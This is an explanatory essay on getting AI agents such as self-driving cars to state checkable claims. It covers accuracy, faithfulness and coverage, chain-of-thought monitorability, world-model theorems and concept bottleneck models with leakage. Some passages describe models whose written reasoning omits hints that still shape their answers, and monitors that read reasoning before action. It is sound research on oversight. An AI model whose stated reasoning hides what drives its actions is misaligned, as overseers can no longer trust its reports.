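# Making AI models state checkable claims about the world, not only act

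## What is a checkable claim about the world?

An AI system that acts in the world, such as the software that drives a car or moves a robot arm, can output only actions, or it can also output statements about its situation, including which objects are nearby, what it assumes, and what will happen if it acts in a certain way. A statement of this kind, which could be true or false, is a world-model claim. Engineers and safety researchers want such claims because a person or a program can compare them with the world. If the system outputs only actions, they can judge only the results.

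Two versions of the same self-driving car approach a crosswalk at 12 metres per second, about 43 kilometres an hour. The silent version takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory, a series of planned future positions, in which the car slows down and stops. The reporting version outputs the same trajectory and a line of text: "Pedestrian in the crosswalk; I assume she keeps walking; if I brake now I stop four metres short."

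"Pedestrian in the crosswalk" is a state claim, a claim about what is true now. The claim that she will keep walking is an assumption, something the plan treats as true although no sensor has observed it. The clause about braking is a predicted consequence, a claim about what will happen if the car takes a given action. To test any of them, a checker (a person, a program or another model) needs ground data, an independent record to compare the claim with.

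| Claim | Type | Ground data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the crosswalk | State claim | A human label on the same camera frame; a return from a laser sensor; in simulation, the simulator's true state |
| She keeps walking | Assumption | The next two seconds of the recording |
| If I brake now I stop four metres short | Predicted consequence | The measured gap after braking; if the car did not brake, a simulator run from the same moment |

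For some claims, no ground data exist. If a car swerves instead of braking, for example, nobody can observe where braking would have left it, so the answer is only as accurate as the simulator that produced it.

The prediction about braking also assumes, without saying so, that the road is dry. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ covers a distance of $v^2/2b$. If the tyres allow 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 12 metres and stops four metres short of the pedestrian, who is 16 metres ahead. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 18 metres, two more than it has. Had a sensor measured the grip of the tyres, "the road is dry" would have been a state claim, because the type of a claim depends on how the system arrived at it as well as on its wording.

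### Accuracy, faithfulness and coverage

Accuracy means that a claim matches the world. Faithfulness means that the action depends on the claim in the way the output suggests. Coverage means that the stated claims include everything that matters to the decision. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose the reporting car writes that the thing in the crosswalk is a drifting plastic bag, and drives on for that reason. The report is complete and the action follows from it, but the report is inaccurate because the thing is a child in a white coat. A false state claim of this sort contributed to an accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, when a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which also struck her. According to Cruise, which ran the robotaxi, its software classified the frontal impact as a side impact. The car then dragged her about 20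 feet as it pulled forward.

Now suppose the car stops and correctly describes the pedestrian, but it would have braked at the painted stripes whether or not anyone was standing on them. The description is true and includes everything a careful driver would need to decide to stop. But if an engineer deleted the pedestrian from the car's claims, the car would still brake. This is a failure of faithfulness, and editing the claims in this way is the usual test for it.

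For coverage there is a real example. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model, which means that it takes in images and text and outputs actions, here after writing out its reasoning. At one junction the reasoning was to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight ahead was green. The light was green. The car, however, was turning left, and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted text that named the arrow and called for a stop, the planned trajectory slowed towards a halt. The original text was therefore true as far as it went, and the action was sensitive to the text; the trouble was the missing arrow. (The substituted text changed the order as well as the fact, so the example cannot show which of them moved the car.)

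*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage more exactly for reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer. Emmons and colleagues score a trace from 0 to 4 on whether it contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the model's output. They distinguish coverage from faithfulness, which they think nobody can measure directly without fully interpreting a model's internal computation. They also distinguish it from consistency, so a trace with all the necessary steps scores 4 even if other parts of it contradict the answer. Their measure applies only to tasks that the model has solved correctly. Driving needs a broader definition of coverage, because the yellow arrow mattered whether or not the model used it.

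### Two routes from input to action

Faithfulness is easier to discuss with a diagram. Write $x$ for the input, $c$ for the claims and $a$ for the action.

```
input x ─────► claims c ─────► action a
   │                              ▲
   └──────────────────────────────┘
        route around the claims
```

The silent car has only the lower route, which goes directly from images to action. A model that writes before it acts usually has both routes, because the part that computes the action receives the images as well as the text. Concept bottleneck models, which compute their output only from named concepts, are designed without the lower route.

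Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, sort language models by how the input affects the answer. In a causal chain, the input affects the answer only through the written reasoning. In a common cause structure, the input drives both, and the reasoning explains the answer without influencing it. In full connection, the input affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. In isolation, neither the reasoning nor a misleading hint in the question measurably changes the answer. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with random reasoning and, separately, planted a wrong answer in the question. With random reasoning, the accuracy of GPT-4, an older language model, fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition. Its answers therefore depended heavily on the written reasoning in multiplication but hardly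 at all in addition, so finding that a model's reasoning is faithful on one task does not show that it is faithful on another.

Statisticians call the effect along the route through $c$ the indirect effect, and the effect along the route around it the direct effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measures both for hints that researchers slipped into exam questions, and finds that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. A text with real influence on the action may therefore still have poor coverage, because it can leave out the information behind that influence.

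### What the claims are wanted for

One use of a checkable claim is to locate an error. In March 2018 a test car with Uber's self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system's label for her switched among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the neighbouring lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time the label switched, the system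 also treated her as a new object and lost her tracking history.

A log of trajectories alone would have shown only that the car failed to brake in time. The logged claims show that detection worked, but a state claim was wrong and led to a wrong assumption. These claims were internal records of a system built in separate modules, not sentences. A single network trained to map images directly to steering doesn't produce such records unless someone makes it do so.

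Checking claims can also reveal when a model takes the right action based on a false belief. Imagine that the car stops at the crosswalk, as it should, but writes "red light ahead" when the light is green. A test that scores trajectories gives the car full marks, and the misreading goes uncorrected until it makes the car stop in moving traffic. For this reason, the judge that Karnik and colleagues used to label reasoning could fail it either for being false about the world or for proposing the wrong behaviour.

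Checkable claims matter most for safety when they give warning before harm occurs. The model writes its text before it moves, so a separate program that knows the road is wet can redo the braking calculation and reject the claim that the car will stop "four metres short" while there is still time to brake earlier or harder. Karnik and colleagues trained a monitor that reads unfinished reasoning alongside the camera images and estimates whether the finished reasoning will be correct. On driving, it agreed with an AI judge in 88.9% of cases. But a warning leads to a better action only if correcting the text changes the action. In one example from a robot arm, the model wrote that the gripper already held an object when it did not, and correcting the text hardly changed the movement.

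### Stated claims and decoded beliefs

Researchers can also study what a model has registered by examining its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the scene from these activations. Many papers call the prediction the model's belief. It differs from a stated claim because the model never outputs it, and because the researcher chooses the question and needs labelled examples and access to the network.

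*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what a language model reported with what it did while navigating a small text maze with a key and a locked door. When asked which neighbouring cells were walls, the model answered correctly for every direction in 15 test positions. Probes on the same positions, read before the model began to reason, were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Yet in three cases the model correctly reported a wall and still moved into it. Three cases are only an illustration, and the researchers asked their questions in a separate run, so the answers may draw on information that the model did not use when it chose its move.

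Probes have a similar weakness, since they can decode information from the activations that the model doesn't act on. When Okcu and colleagues pushed the activations in a direction associated with a particular action, the model chose that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a push in a random direction. By contrast, adding one sentence to the written reasoning, stating that the runner-up action was correct, changed the choice in every case where the model gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. The researchers note that other edits to the activations might have worked better.

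### Does a capable agent have a world model to report?

Asking a model to state claims about the world assumes that it represents the world internally. A car that outputs only trajectories might instead react directly to its inputs, and we could not tell from the trajectories alone. The idea of an internal representation goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in which they try out actions before taking them (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, 2026). Such a representation is now called a world model, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines as an internal model of "latent state, observation formation, and action-conditioned dynamics", meaning the state of the world behind the sensor readings, how that state produces the readings, and how actions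 change it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently general agent must have learned the last of these parts. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent always observes the true state, every state is reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ stages, such as "reach this state, then that one", and its choices involve no randomness. The central assumption is a bound on regret: for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. Write $p$ for any one of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$. From the agent's choices alone one can then compute an estimate $\hat{p}$ whose error stays within a known limit:

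$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\;p\,(1-p)}$$

The proof offers the agent bets and infers a probability from its choices, without asking for one directly. Suppose the unknown is the chance that a car skids when it brakes on a certain wet patch. The agent must brake there 20 times, and its first move commits it either to "at most $k$ skids" or to "more than $k$". A competent agent picks the more likely option. If it prefers "more than" up to $k=5$ and "at most" from $k=6$ onwards, the chance of a skid is about 6 in 20.

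The bound tightens as the goals get longer. With $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of up to 101 stages, the estimate of a true probability of 0.3 is off by at most 0.07. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound allows an error of about 0.005, five times the probability itself. The agent therefore need not have learned the probabilities of rare events with any precision, though these are the events a safety checker would most want to know about. The result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step, because an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from their choices.

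In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that violated the theorem's regret bound by failing completely on some goals. They could still recover a world model from these agents, and its average error fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world. The extension holds for goals about the true state of the world. An agent can reach such a goal without detecting that it has done so. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without containing a model of the underlying world.

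Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that any suboptimal agent that decides from the current state alone will break the regret bound on some goal, if goals can be long enough. One can still certify single transitions on which the agent performs well. Outside the certified transitions, any model that fits the agent's behaviour must differ from the real dynamics. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so someone must still supply the ground data.

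The theorem gives reason to expect that a version of the car that can reach many different long-range goals has learned what braking does on a wet road, which is the kind of knowledge needed to predict consequences. It gives no such assurance about state claims like "pedestrian in the crosswalk", because the original theorem assumes the agent is given the true state. The procedure yields a table of probabilities over states that a researcher has listed beforehand, and never requires the agent to produce a sentence. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

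Experiments can therefore test whether an agent can put into words what its behaviour implies. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 differently worded questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in a game of deception is the hidden enemy. From the answers they inferred one number per case, a degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers, but in weak models it did much worse. The result is encouraging for stated claims, though the unknowns were all yes-or-no matters and each decision stood alone, unlike the case of a 16-metre gap closing at 12 metres per second. The test also measures only whether a model's words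 match its choices, so a model could pass with probabilities that are consistently wrong about the world.

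## How can a network be made to act through named concepts?

A designer can prevent a network from bypassing its claims by splitting it in two and giving the second part only the claims as input. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named this design and studied it systematically in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Researchers had already used it in 2009 to recognise faces and identify animals, but end-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to answer, soon became more accurate.

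The first part of the network, $g$, takes the input $x$ and outputs $k$ numbers, one for each concept on a list people wrote beforehand. The second part, $f$, computes the output from those numbers, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. For the car at the crosswalk, the list might include "pedestrian in the crosswalk", "metres to the nearest obstacle" and "light is green", and $f$ would control the brakes using these three values, without access to the images. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to $k$ units and add a training penalty for each unit's error in predicting its concept. The network needs concept labels only during training, and afterwards it predicts the concepts itself.

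### Two losses and three ways to train

Each training example contains an input $x$, the true concept values $c$ and the correct output $y$. A concept loss $L_C$ measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, and a task loss $L_Y$ measures how far the final output is from $y$. There are three ways to combine the two losses.

In independent training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from inputs, $f$ separately learns to predict outputs from the true concepts, and the two meet only at test time. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions, which lets it adapt to $g$'s usual mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

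$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x_i),\, c_i\big) \Big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on getting the concepts right. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the labels stop mattering and the result is an ordinary network. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training turns into sequential training.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two data sets. The first had 36,369 records of knee X-rays. The concepts were ten features, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and the output was a four-level arthritis grade. The second had 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

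| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade (scale 0 to 3) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce performance, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, the ordinary network performed better. Joint training closed most of the gap because it can adjust the concepts to improve the final answer, but an adjusted concept can carry information that its label does not cover. This problem is called leakage.

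A small piece of theory suggests why a bottleneck can help at all. Suppose the input has $d$ dimensions, the concepts are noisy linear functions of the input, and the output is a noisy linear function of the concepts. Let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the output. Call a model's error beyond that of the best possible predictor its excess error. With many training examples, Koh and colleagues prove that

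$$\frac{\text{excess error with independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without}} \;\le\; \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

With 1,000 input dimensions, ten concepts, and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the output, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the bottleneck removes at least 90% of the excess error. However, the proof assumes that the input affects the output only through the concepts, which isn't true of many real tasks.

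The models mostly predicted the concepts accurately. On the birds, the bottleneck models got about 3% of attributes wrong, against 9% for probes that tried to read the same attributes from an ordinary network's activations. But the bird figure makes the models look more accurate than they are. Crowdworkers had labelled the photographs inconsistently, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label, even a young bird with different plumage. The labels therefore describe the species and are weak ground data for a state claim about the bird in the picture. The X-ray labels, by contrast, described each knee separately.

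Naming concepts also made the bird models less dependent on the background. The researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. They warn that an arbitrary list of concepts might not have helped.

### Correcting a concept by hand

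Since $f$ takes only the concepts as input, a person can overwrite one of them and rerun $f$. If the model reports a bone spur and the radiologist can see that it is a flaw in the image, she sets that value to "none" and gets a new grade. This intervention changes the model's claim, not the knee or the image.

In the 2020 experiments, a program stood in for the radiologist, replacing predicted values with the recorded labels, most of which came from a single radiologist. It first corrected the concept that had helped most when corrected on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also rose substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes, and the simulated expert never made a mistake.

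Correcting the concepts did not always help. In a joint model with a very low $\lambda$, replacing the predicted X-ray concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. Its $f$ had learned from the network's own version of "bone spur", so the radiologist's version was an unfamiliar input. The independently trained model's $f$ had learned from true concepts, so it did slightly worse than the others with no corrections and best with all ten. Koh and colleagues could not explain why corrections also worked less well when $f$ was a single linear layer, even though concept and grade accuracy had been similar beforehand.

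An engineer who knows only that a car's claims are 97% accurate cannot infer that correcting the other 3% will improve its driving. To find out, someone has to make the corrections and measure whether the driving improves.

### A tissue map between scan and referral

The intermediate layer can be a labelled picture instead of a short list. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that analyses a three-dimensional scan of the retina. A first network assigns each point of the scan to one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the image. A second network receives only this tissue map and recommends urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation. A clinician who doubts the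 recommendation can check the map to see where the system located features such as a pocket of fluid or a detached layer.

The first network learned from 877 scans in which people had outlined the tissues by hand, on only about three of each scan's 128 slices. It then drew maps for 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, and the second network learned from those maps and the correct referrals. This method was named sequential training two years later.

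The system made wrong recommendations for 5.5% of 997 new patients. The two best of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% when they had only the scan, and five of the eight came close to the system when they also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed urgent referral. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from scan to referral, and its error rate was also 5.5%, so including the map did not reduce accuracy.

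Separating the system into two networks helped when it was tested on scans from another manufacturer's machine. The error rate on 116 patients jumped to 46.6%, and the maps showed that the first network was misreading the unfamiliar images and marking retinal layers that weren't there. The researchers retrained that network with 152 hand-labelled scans from the new machine and left the second network unchanged. Errors fell to four in 116, or 3.4%. An end-to-end network has no intermediate maps to inspect, so the researchers could not have located the fault this way or been confident that any part of the network could be kept.

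The map also allows only one label per point, and the researchers say it may not contain all the information needed for a diagnosis in other areas of medicine.

### From classifiers to agents

A policy is the part of an agent that turns observations into actions, and it can have a bottleneck as well. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, splits the policy so that the agent first estimates a set of concepts, such as its own position and its partner's, and then chooses an action from those estimates alone. Training minimises

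$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda L_C$$

Here $L_{RL}$ is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains the network to choose actions that earn reward, and $L_C$ is again the error in the concepts. In a game, the ground data need no separate labelling, because the simulator tracks the true position of everything at every step.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much training favours accurate concepts over reward. If it is low, the agent can use the unit labelled "partner's position" for any signal that earns points. A high value makes the network learn to describe details that don't affect the task. Grupen used 0.1 in a cooking game and reports that agents with bottlenecks could match those without.

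In this game two agents fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it. Grupen overwrote each agent's concepts about its partner with fixed values and measured the reward. The reward collapsed for a pair that had divided the work between them, but did not change for a pair in which each agent cooked alone on its own side of the kitchen. Overwriting one concept at a time showed that the cooperating pair relied almost wholly on which way the partner was facing. Values drawn from the normal range gave the same pattern, so unusual numbers confusing the network do not explain it. This tests whether the concepts are faithful, meaning that the agents act on them, but not whether they are accurate.

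True concept values can also help a policy after it leaves the simulator. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), corrections from a source that knew these values partly made up for the performance agents lost when they moved from simulation to reality.

### The Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

Many actions depend on relations between objects. To return a ball, an agent needs to know how far the ball is above its paddle, not just the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) therefore chains several bottlenecks together. Its successive concept bottleneck agents first list the objects on the screen with their properties, then use fixed formulas to calculate distances and speeds, and finally choose an action from these values. The last step begins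 as a small neural network, which the researchers convert into a decision tree, a series of threshold tests that a person can follow.

They trained such agents on nine Atari video games. In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that slide up and down, the tree showed that the agent placed its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. Unlike the paddle, the ball also flickers on the screen.

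To confirm this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary deep networks, although heat maps of the pixels that influenced them had looked reasonable, highlighting the ball and both paddles. To fix this, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again, and the new agent could play both versions.

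Checking the accuracy of the agent's facts would not have revealed this failure, because the agent had the paddle's position right and its moves did depend on that position. The problem was that it relied on the paddle's position, which only happened to predict the ball's. An observer could discover this only because the tree shows which facts lead to which move.

The agents scored at least as well as the deep networks in all nine games, but the comparison favours them. People had pruned the agents' lists of concepts and, in a skiing game, added extra rewards that the deep networks did not get. The object list was also nearly perfect, because software read it from the game's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, neural versions of the agents learned about as well as before in every game but one.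 Still, the experiments test the step from concepts to actions much more than the step from pixels to concepts, which a car would also need because it has no ready-made list of pedestrians.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) puts a bottleneck of concepts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave, inside a learned world model. On a collection of robot tasks, the model's accuracy averaged 91.9% across the concepts. This average can hide poor performance on rare concepts, since a model that always predicts "absent" is usually right about them.

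### What the design costs

Training the network requires concept labels. A simulator can produce them automatically, and a doctor who is already studying an X-ray may be able to add them with little extra effort, but for most data they add work to every training example.

The list of concepts is also fixed, and training tends to shorten it. Koh and colleagues began with 18 features of the knee and dropped eight because at least 95% of the X-rays lacked them and keeping them made the grades less accurate. Cysts were among the eight, so the resulting model cannot report one. The equivalent for a car would be dropping "child on the road" because few of the training videos show one.

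A car with a strict bottleneck and no concept for turn arrows has no proper way to respond to one. The car that wrote about the green light could still have responded to the yellow arrow it omitted, because it also had the images. Gaps in a strict bottleneck's concept list therefore lead to bad driving, which is easier to notice in testing than an omission in text but no less dangerous on the road.

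Accuracy suffers whenever the concepts do not determine the output. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing classifier whose only relevant concept is "top". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all produce the same concept values, so $f$ must give all three the same label. If they are equally common, $f$ can label at most a third of them correctly, however it is trained. The knee data had the same problem, because the ten features could not separate most X-rays of the two lowest arthritis grades, and the researchers merged those grades into one.

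The usual remedy for an incomplete list of concepts is a side-channel, an extra connection that carries unnamed information from the input to the output. It restores accuracy but also lets the network bypass the named concepts. If a radiologist deletes the bone spur from the concepts, the side-channel may still pass on the evidence for it. Kalampalikis and colleagues penalise reliance on the side-channel during training and measure how much of the prediction depends on it. Their models performed as well as ordinary networks when concepts were missing from the list. The designer can therefore choose how much of the decision goes through named concepts, but gives up the guarantee that all of it does.

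### Bottlenecks in language models

Choosing a vocabulary of concepts is even harder for text, because nobody can list in advance everything a sentence might be about. Most recent work uses another language model to choose them. According to *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 to infer the concepts, without human labelling. That paper itself, which is about recognising hate speech, uses plain adjectives as concepts because people can easily check whether one fits a text. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts editable concepts at any layer of an existing model. Sun and colleagues' CB-LLM (2025) adds a side-channel and, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), uses adversarial training to keep information about the named concepts out of it.

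In October 2025, another survey, *Explainability of Large Language Models*, still found only "a few but promising studies" of bottlenecks in large language models. Much of the work sorts texts into categories. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), from November, places concepts at several layers, whereas many earlier designs had a single stage near the output. The paper compares its design with two of those earlier ones on classifying news articles by topic.

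The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The team used software to tag millions of documents and merge the tags into a vocabulary of over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The concept layer sits just before the model computes a score for each possible token. Each score is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see how much a concept added to a token's score and can strengthen or weaken that concept.

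Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and the loss did not grow with more computing power. The models also predicted the concepts more accurately and routed more of each prediction through them. This is good evidence against the old belief that a concept bottleneck must reduce performance more as models improve.

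But the bottleneck is not strict, since a second channel carries whatever the 33,000 concepts leave out. The labels also come from a machine annotator, so a high score for concept accuracy means that the model agrees with that annotator. And the concepts describe passages of text, so a concept for road accidents may be active because the model is writing a novel, a news report or a warning. Its activation is not a claim that there is a pedestrian in the crosswalk. The concepts in the cooking game and in Pong do express claims of that kind, but about small worlds in which a program could list every object.

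## Do named concepts carry only what their labels say?

A concept in a bottleneck is usually a score between 0 and 1, which people read as yes or no. Suppose a car has a concept "red light" and any score above 0.5 counts as red. The score is 0.91 when the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing, 0.99 when the light is red and the crosswalk is empty, and 0.02 when the light is green. A checker who compares these scores with the camera images finds the concept right every time. But the next layer receives the exact score, so it can learn to stop well short of the crosswalk at 0.91 and roll up to the line at 0.99.

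Joint training can produce this code for pedestrians without anyone designing it. Under the usual logarithmic loss, scoring a red light at 0.91 instead of 0.99 raises the concept loss by only about 0.08, and if that loss has a low weight, a better action easily makes up for the increase. If an engineer then sets the score to 1.00 to make sure the car treats the light as red, the reading stays the same, but the car rolls towards the pedestrian.

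### Two kinds of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separate task leakage from leakage between concepts. In task leakage, a score contains more information about the correct output than the true concept does. In leakage between concepts, two scores have more information in common than the two true concepts have. The measures use entropy $H$, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits, and mutual information $I(a;b)$, the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. With $c_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $s_i$ for its score and $y$ for the correct output, the task leakage of concept $i$ is

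$$T_i = \frac{I(s_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}$$

For leakage between concepts, the researchers first scale the information that two quantities share by their entropies, $N(a,b) = I(a;b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$, and then compare the scores with the true concepts:

$$B_{ij} = N(s_i, s_j) - N(c_i, c_j)$$

In both measures a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose half of the car's frames show a green light, a quarter a red light with a pedestrian, and a quarter a red light without one. The correct action (drive on, stop short or roll up to the line) then has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The true colour of the light provides 1 bit of this and the score provides all 1.5, so the task leakage is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If the list also has a concept "pedestrian", with clean scores of 0 and 1, the leakage between the two concepts is 0.74 − 0.35 = 0.39. If an engineer deletes a false pedestrian from that list, the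 light's score still encodes the pedestrian.

Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal this. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on one synthetic data set, and each got over 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the outputs right. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The first model did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts, but the second fell 30 percentage points short. The second model used unbounded scores instead of probabilities, which gave it more room to store extra information.

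Across eight data sets, the task leakage score correlated with this shortfall at between 0.49 and 0.84. The researchers trace leakage to four causes: too little weight on the concept loss, scores that can hold more information than the label, an incomplete list of concepts, and a final layer too simple for the true relation between concepts and output. The last cause may explain why Koh and colleagues found that corrections worked less well with a linear final layer. Raising the weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but never removed it.

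*CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, uses the task measure. That measure needs true concept labels, and it examines one score at a time, so it can miss information that the network has spread over several scores. It can also miss a leak when a concept is badly learned, because the information the score lacks about the concept offsets the extra information it carries.

### The missing constraint

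Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from how these models are defined. Training rewards each unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing more, so a unit that encoded the entire image would still meet the requirement.

To fix this, the researchers penalize $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that the unit $Z_j$ still gives about the input image $X$ once the true concept $C_j$ is known. If it is zero, every image with a red light produces the same distribution of values in the "red light" unit, regardless of who is crossing. Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large network, so they train each unit to be predictable from its concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty becomes the squared distance between the unit's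 value and a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Random noise added to the unit blurs any remaining differences. The scores 0.91 and 0.99 correspond to raw values of about 2.3 and 4.6 before the network converts them to probabilities, and the penalty pulls both towards 3.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some known image features off the concept list, then measured how much the units reduced the uncertainty that remained about those features once the true concepts were known.

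| Images | Hidden information in units: ordinary → strongest penalty | Task accuracy: ordinary → strongest penalty | Task accuracy with yes-or-no concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100% → 30.1% | 29.7% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Birds, 200 species | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% | 75.5% |

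In the first two rows, the task was to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts had little to do with shape. A working bottleneck should therefore have done badly, but the ordinary models were almost perfect, so most of their accuracy must have come through the leak. Their units even carried information about features unrelated to the task, removing 7.4% and 20.6% of the uncertainty about those features.

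The penalty removed the leakage completely in these simple drawn scenes but did much less on the photographs, where the researchers concede that full removal remains hard. Street scenes resemble the photographs more than the drawings. A weaker penalty still made corrections by hand more effective on the photographs, whereas in ordinary models correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error.

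*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related penalty and reports the lowest leakage of the models it compares, even with many concepts missing from the list. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper measures leakage with two older scores that Parisini and colleagues found to be well above zero for models that cannot leak.

### Rounding to yes or no

A simpler remedy is to pass only a 1 or a 0 to the final layer. The scores 0.91 and 0.99 both become 1, so the difference between them can no longer encode pedestrians. The last column of the table gives results for a model that does this. On the first two tasks it did about as badly as the model with the strongest penalty, which suggests that rounding blocks the leak to the output just as well.

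Almudévar and colleagues call this rounding ad hoc because the units before it keep their hidden information (28.2% on the robot arm images, against 28.1% for the ordinary model). That is a problem for anyone who reads the raw scores or reuses the units for another task. A checker who wants to know what the action depends on has less reason to worry, since the final layer never receives the raw values. On varied images, I expect rounding to be safer than the penalty, because it always removes the extra digits, while the penalty only discourages them.

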